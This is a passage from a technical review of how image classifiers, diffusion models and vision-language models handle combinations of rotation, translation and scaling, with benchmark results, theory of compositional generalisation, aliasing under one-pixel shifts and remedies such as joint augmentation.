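The other three models solved at most 2 of 50 in any test with new sequences. "New" means only that the sequence does not appear in the five examples, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. Gemini did better on longer sequences than on new pairs, so length alone does not explain its errors. With samples this small, 14 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 42 per cent.

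A second set of prompts replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary codes, so the model had to infer each operation from the examples. The paper reports that names helped every model but one, but in its table, o3 did better with the codes in six of seven tests.

### Practice with changing rules

A network can learn to combine operations if its training requires it. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks with different rules, so that it has to work out each task's rules from examples.

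Each task, or episode, links three cues to three operations. For example, L-shaped objects might move down by one cell, green objects might flip, and any object that shares the grid with a certain grey object might grow by a row. A green L-shaped object would then move and flip. The network receives twelve worked examples, two for each cue alone and two for each pair of cues. It must then transform an object with all three cues, a combination that none of the examples shows.

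The links change from episode to episode, so memorising that green means "flip" doesn't help the network. The training set had 82,908 episodes. The test episodes required triples of operations that were absent from training, such as a move, a rotation and an extension, but each operation had appeared in other training triples.

A network with 5.7 million parameters got 78.3 per cent of the test grids entirely right, and averaged 86.7 per cent over four splits of the data. On the same task, GPT-4o scored 1.0 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.5 per cent. Those models are now old and, unlike the small network, had no training on this kind of puzzle. But o3-mini reached 64.0 per cent when its three examples showed the full combination of operations, so building the combination from parts accounted for much of its difficulty.

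An 8-billion-parameter language model that its developers had tuned for similar puzzles scored 0.7 per cent, then 78.2 per cent after further training on the worked examples of the test episodes. Practice with changing rules is therefore not the only way to get this result.

Mondorf and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Version of the method | Grids entirely correct (%) |
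|---|---|
| Complete | 86.7 |
| Without the examples of single operations | 75.3 |
| Without the extra training task of copying the examples' outputs | 69.1 |
| Without the examples of pairs | 21.0 |

The last row shows that the network could go from pairs to triples, but it did much worse going from single operations to triples, and those results varied widely between divisions of the data. COGITAO's networks were also tested on triples after training on singles and pairs, and they scored 4 to 8 per cent. The variety of rules in training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, COGITAO's networks received a code for the operations and no worked examples.

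The operations in *Compositional-ARC* include moves and rotations but no scaling. Its "extension" adds cells to one side of an object, which changes the object's shape. In an older experiment, Chang, Levine and colleagues (2018) combined rotation, translation and scaling in *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization*. They placed MNIST digits on a larger black background, enlarged or shrank them, rotated them 45 degrees left or right, and moved them to one of the four edges. Training used 16 of the 20 possible pairs of these changes. The hardest test used all 16 combinations of a scaling, a rotation and a translation, none of which had occurred in training.

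Their system had separate modules for rotating, scaling and translating an image. A controller, trained by trial and error, chose which module to apply at each step. After the last step, a classifier trained only on ordinary digits labeled the result. The system's only feedback was whether that label was right, so it had to learn how to return a digit to its normal pose without being shown.

An ordinary convolutional network did best on the pairs in the training set, and a spatial transformer did best on unseen pairs. On the combinations of three transformations, both scored less than a third as high as the modular system. The spatial transformer applies a single affine transformation, which can undo any such chain, so it failed there because it had not learned to choose the right one.

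However, Chang and colleagues gave the modular system considerable help by building its modules for exactly the three kinds of change in the data and stopping it after one step for each change made to the digit. They also had to introduce the translations gradually, because training on large ones from the start was unstable.

### Drawing a requested size, position or angle

The Visual Generative Lab of Sethi and colleagues tests diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Each model trained from scratch on 10,000 simple images of 64 by 64 pixels, each paired with a number for the object's size, position or rotation. The object was a disc for size and position and an arrow for rotation. The model then had to draw objects for numbers absent from training.

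A disc counted as the right size if its overlap with the correct disc was at least 90 per cent of their combined area, which allows an error of about 5 per cent in the radius. Positions had to be within 2 pixels of the correct value and angles within 5 degrees. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs that differed only in their random starting point. There were three runs each for size and position, and ten for rotation.

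| | Size | Position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | Radius 5 to 20 pixels | Up to 18 pixels from the centre, horizontally and vertically | 45° to 315° |
| Out-of-range test values | Radius 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels beyond the range | 0° to 44° and 316° to 359° |
| Accuracy on training values (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy between training values (%) | 96.8 ± 0.7 | 97.4 ± 3.2 | 100 |
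| Accuracy on out-of-range values (%) | 51.5 ± 7.5 | 29.7 ± 16.8 | 68.0 ± 28.9 |
| Score for always drawing the nearest training value (%) | 7.1 | 0 | 11.2 |

The models could go slightly beyond their training, since they scored well above the rule in the last row. For size, every run was reliable up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 pixels and above. For position, accuracy fell from 49 per cent at 4.6 pixels outside the range to 11 per cent at 5.8 pixels.

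The average for rotation describes none of the ten runs. Four drew nearly every out-of-range angle correctly, and the other six scored between 32 and 63 per cent. Three of those six drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows near 0 degrees, the angle farthest from the training range. All ten runs scored almost the same inside the training range, so no test there could have distinguished the good ones from the bad.

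The table also makes size look harder than rotation because the size test goes much farther outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues compared the factors at equal distances, measured as a fraction of the training range's width. Up to one sixth of that width, every run was perfect on size, but the runs averaged 68.0 per cent on rotation and 29.7 per cent on position.

Larger datasets made no consistent difference, even at 80,000 images. The way the size was given to the network mattered much more. When the network received the size as a sentence encoded by a frozen text encoder, accuracy on sizes between the training values fell from 96.8 to 13.3 per cent, and accuracy on sizes outside the training range was zero.

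Sethi and colleagues also tried eight ready-made text-to-image models and judged them by looser criteria. None followed a requested size better than chance. The best model, FLUX.2 klein, placed the object in the correct cell out of nine 89.4 per cent of the time and pointed an arrow in the correct direction out of eight 74.4 per cent of the time.

### Held-out pairs, and one value out of range

Within the training range, the diffusion models combined geometric factors well once they had trained on enough combinations. The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations, averaged over six runs. Each grid had only 20 positions and either five sizes or four angles.

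| Accuracy (%) by share of combinations in training | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size: position correct | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Position and size: size correct | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and rotation: position correct | 64.9 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Position and rotation: angle correct | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |

In these runs the total number of images grew along with coverage, so the table cannot separate their effects. Sethi and colleagues separated them for colour and shape, using four shapes, eight colours and about 15,000 images in every case. The models drew 38 per cent of held-out combinations correctly at 25 per cent coverage, 90 per cent at 50 per cent coverage and all of them at 75 per cent coverage. Adding images without adding combinations did not consistently improve the results. This agrees with what Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found for classifiers, but nobody has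 repeated the test with a fixed number of images for two geometric factors.

Sethi and colleagues then moved one factor outside its training range and checked whether the others stayed correct. Position accuracy stayed perfect when the size or angle was out of range. An out-of-range position, however, reduced accuracy on familiar sizes from 99.7 to 8.9 per cent, and on familiar angles from 100 to 54.4 per cent. That position was only one step beyond the trained ones, 14 pixels right of the centre instead of at most 7.

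Models that controlled three or four factors at once behaved the same way. In the four-factor model, an out-of-range position lowered size accuracy from 100 to 79.5 per cent and shape accuracy from 100 to 32.0 per cent, while colour accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The effect varied between two runs of a three-factor model with identical settings. Size accuracy fell to 30.9 per cent in one and 84.7 per cent in the other.

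Part of this may be because the picture breaks down as a whole. In the four-factor model and the worse of the two three-factor runs, more than half of the images with an out-of-range position contained a malformed object that matched no shape. Such an object has no proper size either, so it can count as two or three failures. By contrast, the networks that Schott and colleagues trained to estimate factors from existing images estimated the in-range factors almost as accurately when another factor was out of range.

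Models that controlled both position and rotation never drew an out-of-range angle correctly, although models that controlled rotation alone often did. The rotation-only model also trained on more angles, 271 rather than four, and received each as a sine and a cosine, which places 359 degrees next to 0. The model that controlled both had no such encoding and nearly always drew the nearest trained angle.

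### Predicting and measuring a rotation

Vision-language models usually answer in words, so researchers test whether they can carry out a rotation by asking them what the result would be. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026) used pictures of short strings whose characters are still characters after a half turn. For example, 86 becomes 98, because the order reverses and the 6 turns into a 9. Nine open models each had to read the original picture, read the rotated picture, and predict the rotated string from the original picture.

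Seven of the nine models read both pictures correctly between 89 and 99 per cent of the time. None predicted the rotated string more than 6.1 per cent of the time. The high reading scores rule out illegible pictures as the cause of the failed predictions. They are not evidence of a general tolerance to rotation, because the rotated picture is easy to read here, 98 being as ordinary a string as 86.

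The models also did poorly when they were given the string as plain text with no picture. At least part of the failure therefore comes from working out the new string, which involves replacing characters and reversing their order, rather than from vision. Prompts that described the steps did not help consistently. For 68 drawings and icons whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down, the models predicted the new meaning 9 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 59 per cent when they were shown the rotated picture.

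*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models on judging how far an object had turned between two photographs, and also recorded human scores. The photographs showed 73 products on a turntable, so the rotation is in depth and part of the object goes out of view.

| Accuracy (%) | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 87.8 | 97.9 | 100 |
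| Is the rotation below, at or above 90°? | 37.9 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Is it small, medium or large? | 40.5 | 53.1 | 88.9 |

Guessing would score 33.3 per cent on the last two questions. GPT-5.4 also chose the correct photograph after a described rotation only 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.2 per cent for people. When three of the open models had to choose the exact angle from a list, between 92 and almost 100 per cent of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The same three answers dominated when Wang and colleagues removed the pictures, so they come largely from the models' language biases. People chose the exact angle only 56.5 per cent of the time, but their errors were usually close, such as 45 degrees instead of 30.

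Wang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the models' internal codes to test whether they contained the information. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, classifiers on the image encoders' output scored about 98 for whether the object had rotated, 28 to 30 for whether the rotation was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 for the exact angle. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so these scores are minimum estimates of what the encoders store. The encoders clearly register that a rotation has happened, but they may not record its size precisely.

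The models did not make full use of even this limited information. A linear classifier applied to the last internal step before the answer beat the model's own answer of small, medium or large by 17 to 19 points on the same scale. Fan and colleagues had found a similar loss for the direction of arrows in LLaVA-1.5, but it occurred earlier, between the image encoder and the language model. Wang and colleagues also trained a small decoder to read rough rotation information from the encoder, then gave that information to the model as text without changing the model. Average accuracy on the benchmark's eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points in the three models they tried.

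## Why tolerance to each transformation does not give tolerance to all

A classifier that tolerated every rotation and every translation perfectly could not fail on a combination of the two. Let f be the classifier, x an image, R a rotation and T a translation. If f is exactly invariant to both, then

f(TRx) = f(Rx) = f(x)

The left-hand equality holds because f is invariant to translation, and the right-hand one because f is invariant to rotation. If f is also invariant to scaling, the argument extends to every similarity transformation.

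The argument assumes that f ignores each transformation on every image, including images that another transformation has already altered. Its left-hand equality requires f to ignore a shift of the rotated image Rx, whereas a test of translation alone shifts the upright image x. Trained networks satisfy this assumption only approximately, and often only for images that resemble their training data.

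### How small errors combine

Let D measure the difference between two outputs, such as the change in the probability that the classifier assigns to "school bus". By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

D(f(TRx), f(x)) ≤ D(f(Rx), f(x)) + D(f(TRx), f(Rx))

The joint error is at most the rotation error on the original image plus the translation error on the rotated image. Single-transformation tests measure the first error but not the second, because they translate only the original image. Training on single transformations does not limit the second error.

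Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to "school bus" for an upright, centred bus, 0.75 when the bus is tilted and 0.80 when it is near the edge. The rotation error is 0.15 and the translation error is 0.10. If shifting the tilted bus also lowered the probability by at most 0.10, the probability for a tilted bus near the edge would be at least 0.65. But if the shift lowers it by 0.45, the probability falls to 0.30, and the classifier may answer "snowplough". Testing rotation and translation separately cannot reveal this. Applying the shift first doesn't help, because the bound then depends on the rotation error on the shifted image, which is also unknown.

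A combination can also change the label because the effects of the transformations add up. Suppose the correct label's score is 0.25 higher than the runner-up's, and a rotation and a shift each reduce this lead by 0.15, regardless of any other change to the image. Either change alone leaves a lead of 0.10, so the label is still correct, but both together reduce the lead to −0.05 and make the label wrong. If every image were like this, the classifier would have 100 per cent accuracy on each transformation alone and zero on the two together.

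Below, "compounding error" means this adding-up, and "interaction" means that one transformation does more damage when another is present. Accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish the two. In the random tests of Engstrom and colleagues, for example, shifting lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on upright photographs and 14.5 points on rotated ones. On ImageNet the drops were 2.8 and 4.5 points. Interaction could produce this pattern, but so could compounding error, because rotation leaves many correct answers with a smaller lead over the next most likely class.

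Experiments differ on how well learned tolerance carries over to unfamiliar images. Azulay and Weiss concluded that augmentation makes convolutional networks invariant only for images very similar to those in the training set. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) took networks that had learned invariance from transformed handwritten digits and tested them on transformed pictures of clothing. The invariance deteriorated rapidly, even when the data changed only slightly. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that networks kept some of the rotation invariance they had learned from augmentation when tested on unfamiliar kinds of images. A tilted bus is much closer to an upright bus than a shirt is to a digit, so the interaction between rotation and translation may well be milder than the clothing test suggests.

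### One-pixel shifts

A one-pixel translation can change a network's answer. Adding up a convolutional layer's responses over all positions would remove the effect of a shift, but many networks subsample at several layers, keeping only every second response, so the sum can still change.

A filter that responds only when an object part is exactly at its centre gives the responses 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 across positions 0 to 5 if the part is at position 2. Keeping only positions 0, 2 and 4 leaves 0, 1, 0, which adds up to 1. If the image moves right by one pixel, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the same three positions add up to 0, so the part no longer contributes to the total.

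A filter with a broader response avoids the problem. If it gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, the kept positions add up to 0.5 both before and after the one-pixel shift. The error in the narrow case is aliasing, in which a coarse grid misrepresents a pattern that varies too quickly between its points. According to the sampling theorem, the grid loses no information if its sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the pattern. Azulay and Weiss proved that translation then does not change the total.

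The networks they tested did not meet this condition. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600. They moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, without searching for a harmful direction, and recorded how often the top answer changed. The rate was 5 to 14 per cent for shifted crops, in the networks for which they give exact figures, and 11 to 29 per cent for shrunken photographs on a black background. Classifiers that used a network's early layers as input changed their answer less than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose with depth as subsampling accumulated.

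Aliasing also links errors under translation, rotation and scaling. When an image rotates or changes size slightly, each small region moves by its own amount, so a part can land between the positions the network keeps when it downsamples, as it can under a shift. Resizing an embedded photograph by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels, could also change a network's answer.

Those networks date from before 2018, but larger training sets have not removed the effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224 by 224 pixel crop within a slightly larger photograph, so that one column of pixels left the crop and another entered. They tested models including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on two billion captioned images, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every crop.

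One measure of stability was whether the predicted label stayed the same after the shift. The other was whether the shift changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same class was most similar to the image, based on the encoder's internal code.

| Unchanged after the shift (%) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, random one-pixel shift | 94.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 |
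| Label, worst one-pixel shift | 86.5 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 93.5 |
| Closest picture, random one-pixel shift | 76.0 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Closest picture, worst one-pixel shift | 46.3 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| Label, worst shift of up to nine pixels | 69.8 | 85.7 | 65.3 | 84.2 |

Under the worst one-pixel shift, DINOv2's label stayed the same for 93.5 per cent of the photographs, but the closest picture stayed the same for only 62.4 per cent. The second test is strict, because two pictures of the same class can be almost equally close and a tiny movement of the embedding can swap them. It still matters for combinations, because the embedding can move towards a decision boundary without changing the label, and a further transformation starting from there may change it.

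In the later paper *Alias-Free ViT*, the smallest ordinary transformer used as a baseline also changed its answer after 16 per cent of random wrap-around shifts, and a larger one did so after 9 per cent. Patches contribute to the problem because a shift of less than a patch width changes the contents of every patch instead of moving the patches along.

In the smallest Qwen3-VL model, Wani and colleagues found that the answer changed after 6.2 per cent of shifts, 7.9 per cent of rescalings and 12.2 per cent of rotations. They also found that, on average, shifts moved the model's internal code by 4.1 per cent of the typical distance between the codes of unrelated images, rescalings by 4.8 per cent and rotations by 8.8 per cent. Because these averages are small but not zero, the exact argument at the start of this section does not apply to the model, and errors could compound. None of the one-pixel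 tests shifted an image that had first been rotated, so they don't show whether the transformations interact.

### Three mechanisms in one small transformer

Transforming an image can introduce cropping, blur and aliasing. Santos-Escriche and colleagues avoided these effects by giving transformers the coordinates of points on solid shapes, but combinations of transformations were still harder to learn than single ones.

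The networks had two blocks, about 51,000 parameters and, in the main experiments, a single attention head. Attention is the step in which a transformer compares the elements of its input, here points, and mixes information between them according to the resulting scores. Each network trained on a limited number of transformed copies of every shape, then classified newly transformed shapes from the same family of transformations. For example, a network in the "rotation and translation" condition had trained on shapes that had undergone both. The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to learn combinations from examples of combinations, not whether tolerance to single transformations transfers to combinations.

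Mixtures of the three transformations were harder than any one alone. Affine transformations and others that distort angles were the hardest, with worse results even with many copies. On an artificial dataset of spheres and rings, single transformations and mixtures both needed few copies. The difference between them appeared on ModelNet10, a collection of 3D models of ten kinds of object. A test on eight Tetris-like shapes gave the same order of difficulty.

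Santos-Escriche and colleagues then examined how the trained networks achieved each tolerance, and found a different mechanism for each.

For rotation, the networks relied on attention scores that barely change when the shape turns. Each score is a learned product of two points' coordinates. In the simplest case it is the dot product, which depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them. Rotation about the origin preserves both the distances and the angle.

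For translation, all attention concentrated on one point of the shape, a landmark, which was usually the same point wherever the shape moved. The network then subtracted the landmark from every point, leaving relative positions that stay the same when the shape shifts. The subtraction uses the residual connection, which carries a block's input around the attention step and adds it to the result. Without residual connections, a network could not be both accurate and invariant to translation.

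For scaling, the networks used layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of each point's internal numbers and divides by their spread. Doubling all the numbers also doubles the spread, so the result stays the same. The residual connection bypasses this step and carries the original size forward, but the networks made the output of attention much larger than the residual signal, so the original size had little effect.

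These mechanisms need the same parts of the network to behave differently. Suppose attention scores are plain dot products, and take the points A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1). A scores 1 with itself and 1 with B, so it attends to both equally. A quarter turn moves the points to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and both scores are still 1. Moving the original points up by 2 instead gives (1, 2) and (1, 3), and the scores become 5 and 7. Attention exponentiates scores to turn them into shares, so A now gives about 12 per cent of its attention to itself and 88 per cent to B. Scores that suit rotation therefore don't suit translation until the network has subtracted a landmark. Translation and scaling also conflict, because the subtraction needs the residual path, while scaling needs that path to have little influence.

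In principle, a network could meet all the demands by subtracting the landmark in its first block, then taking dot products of the relative positions, and normalising the size in its second block. In the networks trained on one family, the subtraction appeared in the first block and the suppression of size in the second. But training has to produce an arrangement that meets all the demands at once, with a way of choosing the landmark that rotation and scaling do not affect.

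Santos-Escriche and colleagues propose three explanations for the difficulty of mixtures:

- Sparse coverage: With seven numbers to vary instead of three, the same number of copies covers the range more thinly, and almost every copy mixes several changes, so the network rarely sees the effect of one change alone. Sixteen copies could include every pairing of a low and a high value for three numbers, which takes eight, but not for seven numbers, which takes 128.
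- Competing demands: Training has to fit all the mechanisms into the same attention scores and residual path, which may be harder than learning each one separately.
- Compounding error: Finite training gives only approximate invariance, and the errors add up when several transformations occur together.

They tested only the explanation based on competing demands, and only indirectly. If sharing one attention head were the obstacle, adding heads should help, since one could specialise in rotation and another in translation. On the Tetris-like shapes, networks with two or four heads did slightly better on mixtures, possibly because they had more parameters. The heads did not specialise. In the paper's example, one head was more invariant than the other to both rotation and translation. These results weaken the idea that a shortage of heads causes the difficulty, but the heads still add their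 outputs to the same residual path, so the demands could still compete there.

The same study also tested each transformation separately on values outside the training range. Networks trained on rotations below 90 degrees stayed largely invariant up to 180 degrees, and those trained on scale factors of 1 to 1.5 did so up to 2. Networks extended their tolerance least well for translation, although it was among the easiest transformations to learn within the training range. A network can therefore extend its tolerance to one transformation, which makes it less likely that it only memorised examples, but this does not show that the tolerance holds when a second transformation is added.

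The experiment used small networks and point coordinates, which limits how far its findings apply to vision models. A network that receives coordinates can subtract one point from another directly, but an image network receives a grid of colours and has to work out positions first, so its mechanisms may be quite different. The experiment is still useful for vision because it shows that difficulty remains even when the network does not have to process pixels.

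### A theory of summed values

Two theories address combinations held out of training. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyses kernel models, which have fixed internal features and learn only how much weight to give each one. Their output for a new input therefore depends on its similarity to the training inputs. Some neural networks, especially very wide ones, behave approximately like this during training.

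They assumed the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many factor values the inputs share. A small tilted bus would be equally similar to a small upright bus and a large tilted one. They proved that such a model can only add up values attached to the factor values and combinations that it saw in training. Suppose training included every pair of size, angle and position but not a particular triple. The model's output for that triple is

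f = f₁(size) + f₂(angle) + f₃(position) + f₁₂(size, angle) + f₁₃(size, position) + f₂₃(angle, position)

If the training images changed only one factor at a time, the terms for the new pairs are missing too, and the output is f₁ + f₂ + f₃. The model can still fit any training set exactly by attaching a separate value to each complete combination in it, but those values don't help with a new combination.

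A model that scores an image by adding one value for its shape and one for its angle cannot solve tasks whose answer is not such a sum. Suppose it reads the digits 6 and 9, upright or upside down, with +1 standing for "6" and −1 for "9". It is trained on an upright 6 (+1), an upright 9 (−1) and an upside-down 6 (−1, since it reads as 9). If it fits all three, its score for an upside-down 9 is the upright 9's score plus the upside-down 6's minus the upright 6's, which is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The model answers "9", but the correct reading is "6". More images of the three trained cases would not change this.

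Recognising a bus at any angle and size can be written as a sum of separate values for the object, its angle and its size, because the values for angle and size can be zero. Kernel models can still get such tasks wrong in two ways.

One is a memorisation leak. Learning spreads weight over all useful features, including those that stand for complete training combinations, and a new combination receives no contribution from these. Lippl and Stachenfeld worked this out for a task in which the model adds two hidden numbers between −4 and 4. Predictions for new pairs shrink by a factor

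m = pS ÷ (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values of one factor that appear in training with every value of the other, and S measures how strongly the features represent each single factor. S is one half when the features represent only single factors. If S is 0.4 and training includes only pairs that contain a 0, then p = 1 and m = 0.67, so the model predicts about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89 and the prediction to 6.2. When S is one half, m = 1 and the leak disappears.

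The other is a shortcut. In a second task, a context signal determined which of two features decided the answer. When the training set left out the largest block of feature combinations, context alone gave the right answer in two thirds of the training cases. Models that relied on context alone failed on all the new combinations. The same kind of shortcut is likely with the grids of Uselis, Dittadi and Oh in which each size of heart had only one angle.

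Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions in convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and in residual networks and vision transformers on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs. A sum of values predicted the networks' responses well. The networks' answers to new sums shrank as predicted, and more training pairs generally reduced the shrinkage. All three types of network scored above chance on the easier versions of the context task but below chance on the hardest, which suggests that they used the shortcut there.

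These tests varied the categories of two pictures placed side by side, not the angle and size of one object. Real images of the same object at different sizes also violate the similarity assumption, because a small bus resembles a slightly larger one more than a huge one. A network that changes its features during training can, in principle, overcome the restriction to sums.

### Additive and perpendicular codes

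The other theory is a proof by Uselis and colleagues. It shows that if linear classifiers trained on a few combinations are to work on all of them, codes must be sums of perpendicular contributions, one per factor. The proof makes the demanding assumption that retraining on another permitted subset of combinations leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A permitted subset is either a starting combination plus the combinations that differ from it in exactly one factor, or any selection of one more than half of all combinations. With four two-valued factors, that means 5 or 9 combinations out of 16.

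The proof uses the fact that standard training approaches the boundary with the widest margin, provided that a straight boundary can separate the data and training continues long enough. Only the points closest to that boundary determine its position. For the boundary to stay the same whichever subset is used for training, all the codes must be equally close to it. Changing another factor can then only move a code parallel to the boundary, at right angles to the direction that separates the two values.

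A classifier can fail on a new combination of size and tilt even when each transformation adds a fixed change to the model's code. Suppose the codes are points in a plane, with a small upright bus at (0, 0) and a large upright one at (2, 0). If tilting adds (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the change for size, a small tilted bus is at (0, 2). If tilting adds (1.5, 1) instead, which is not perpendicular, a small tilted bus is at (1.5, 1). A size classifier is then trained on the small upright, large upright and large tilted buses. In both cases, the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line through 1 on the horizontal axis. The classifier correctly classifies the tilted bus at (0, 2) as small but misclassifies the one at (1.5, 1) as large.

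If codes are sums, a shift adds the same vector to the code of a tilted bus as to that of an upright one. This changes a linear classifier's scores by the same amount for both, so shift and tilt do not interact. If the directions are also perpendicular, a shift does not affect the object classifier at all. Tolerance to each transformation therefore does give tolerance to all of them when codes are additive and perpendicular.

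The two theories are consistent on this point. The memorisation leak that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe disappears when the features represent only single factors, and such features have additive codes. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models fail because they also have features for complete combinations.

Uselis and colleagues then tested how close existing encoders come to this structure. They used CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and the DINO family, with images from dSprites, MPI3D and a set of animals on backgrounds. They again measured the share of the variation in the codes that a sum of one vector per factor value explains. The encoders scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

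The directions in which different factors changed the code were partly perpendicular, averaging 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Geometric factors followed the pattern in at least one case. In DINOv3's codes for dSprites, changes in vertical position, horizontal position and size each shifted the code in a nearly constant direction. The codes for different rotation angles need not lie on a straight line, because the theory only restricts how different factors relate to one another.

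Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on another 10 per cent. Encoders with more additive codes did better on all three datasets, and this held when the share of combinations used for training varied from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent.

The link between additive codes and accuracy is a correlation across encoders, and better encoders may have both more additive codes and higher accuracy for some other reason. The accuracy scores average over all the factors (six in dSprites), so good results on colour and shape could mask a poor result on angle. The proof covers two values per factor, while the tests extend the same structure to many. The proof also assumes perfect and completely stable generalisation, which no tested encoder achieves.

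### Which explanation fits which experiment

Compounding error requires only small errors on single transformations, which the one-pixel tests found in every ordinary model. It may be enough to explain the ImageNet results of Engstrom and colleagues for random transformations, where joint accuracy was close to what the separate losses imply. It cannot explain the 2025 grid experiments of Uselis, Dittadi and Oh. Those networks made almost no errors on the combinations they had trained on, so they had little error to compound, but their accuracy fell sharply on unseen combinations. Shortcuts and combinations missing from the training data, as in the kernel theory, fit that result much better, although most of those grids paired colours with shapes or backgrounds rather than combining geometric transformations.

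Sparse training coverage is consistent with Madan and colleagues' finding that networks did better on combinations left out of training when the same number of images covered more combinations. It does not explain the errors that remained after Engstrom and colleagues trained networks over the whole test range, where only three parameters varied.

The best evidence for competing demands in image models comes from experiments with separate networks. Madan and colleagues and Camposampiero and colleagues both found that giving each factor its own network or sub-network improved accuracy on unseen combinations. These networks had to report the factors as well as ignore them, so they faced different demands from a classifier that only names the object. Still, their advantage over shared networks was much clearer than the slight gain from extra attention heads in the point-cloud experiment.

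Schott and colleagues' networks did better on dSprites, where only triples of factor values were new, than on MPI3D, where pairs were new. This gives some indirect support to the kernel theory, because a new triple still contains pairs that a kernel model has already assigned values. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot settle whether the theory is right.

A direct test would record the classifier's labels and probabilities for an upright image, a rotated one, a shifted one and one with both changes. If the shift reduces the correct label's lead by the same amount on upright and rotated images, compounding error is enough to explain the joint failures. If the shift reduces the lead more on rotated images, the two transformations interact, and training on each separately would not reduce that extra loss.

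## Remedies in training data and in architecture

To make a network tolerate combined transformations, engineers can add them to the training data, design the network so that its output cannot depend on them, or estimate and undo them before recognition. Most tests of these remedies still apply one transformation at a time.

### Sampling combinations during training

An augmentation program that applies only one of rotation, translation and scaling to each training copy produces images of tilted buses and of shifted buses, but never of a tilted bus near the edge. Every combination can occur if the program draws an angle, a shift and a size independently for each copy.

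Joint sampling still misses many combinations. If a copy counts as extreme when its angle, size and both shifts all lie in the outer fifth of their ranges, a uniform random draw produces one with probability 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Among 100 random copies of a photograph, the chance that at least one is extreme is only about 15 per cent. In general, if the network misclassifies an image at a share p of all settings, k random draws miss all of those settings with probability (1 − p)^k, which is 37 per cent for p = 1 per cent and k = 100.

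The network also learns from other buses, so a missed setting need not cause an error. But the calculation may explain why worst-of-10 training, which searches for damaging settings, did so much better on ImageNet than random augmentation. Joint sampling also makes upright, centred images rare, which may be partly why random augmentation lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' network on unchanged photographs by 10 points.

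Augmentation lengthens training but adds no computation when the network is used. The evidence on combinations is incomplete. Engstrom and colleagues trained on rotation with translation, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues added scaling but used sets of points instead of photographs. Madan and colleagues found that networks learn more from a fixed number of images when the images cover more combinations, which also favours sampling the transformations jointly.

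*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that networks could learn equivariance on their training images, but that every class of model still had a gap on test images and unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Approximate symmetry from a few copies

Averaging a trained model's scores over several transformed copies of the input can make the model more symmetrical without further training. The method resembles the voting that Engstrom and colleagues used. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, worked out how many copies this takes.

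They consider a finite group G, a finite set of transformations in which applying any two in a row gives a member of the set and every member has an inverse. The 100 rotations by multiples of 3.6 degrees are an example. They proved that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, exact invariance requires a transformed copy for every member of G, all with equal weight. Approximate invariance requires a number of copies proportional to log|G| ÷ ε, where |G| is the number of transformations and ε is the share of the original asymmetry that may remain. Asymmetry here is the squared difference between the outputs for an input and its transformed copy, averaged over all inputs.

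A few transformations are enough because they are sampled at random. If a model's score for a bus varies with the angle, the average over n randomly chosen angles has a variance n times smaller, however many angles there are. The logarithm appears because one set of transformations has to work for every model in the class. In the paper's illustration, averaging over five random rotations out of 100 gives a nearly symmetrical function.

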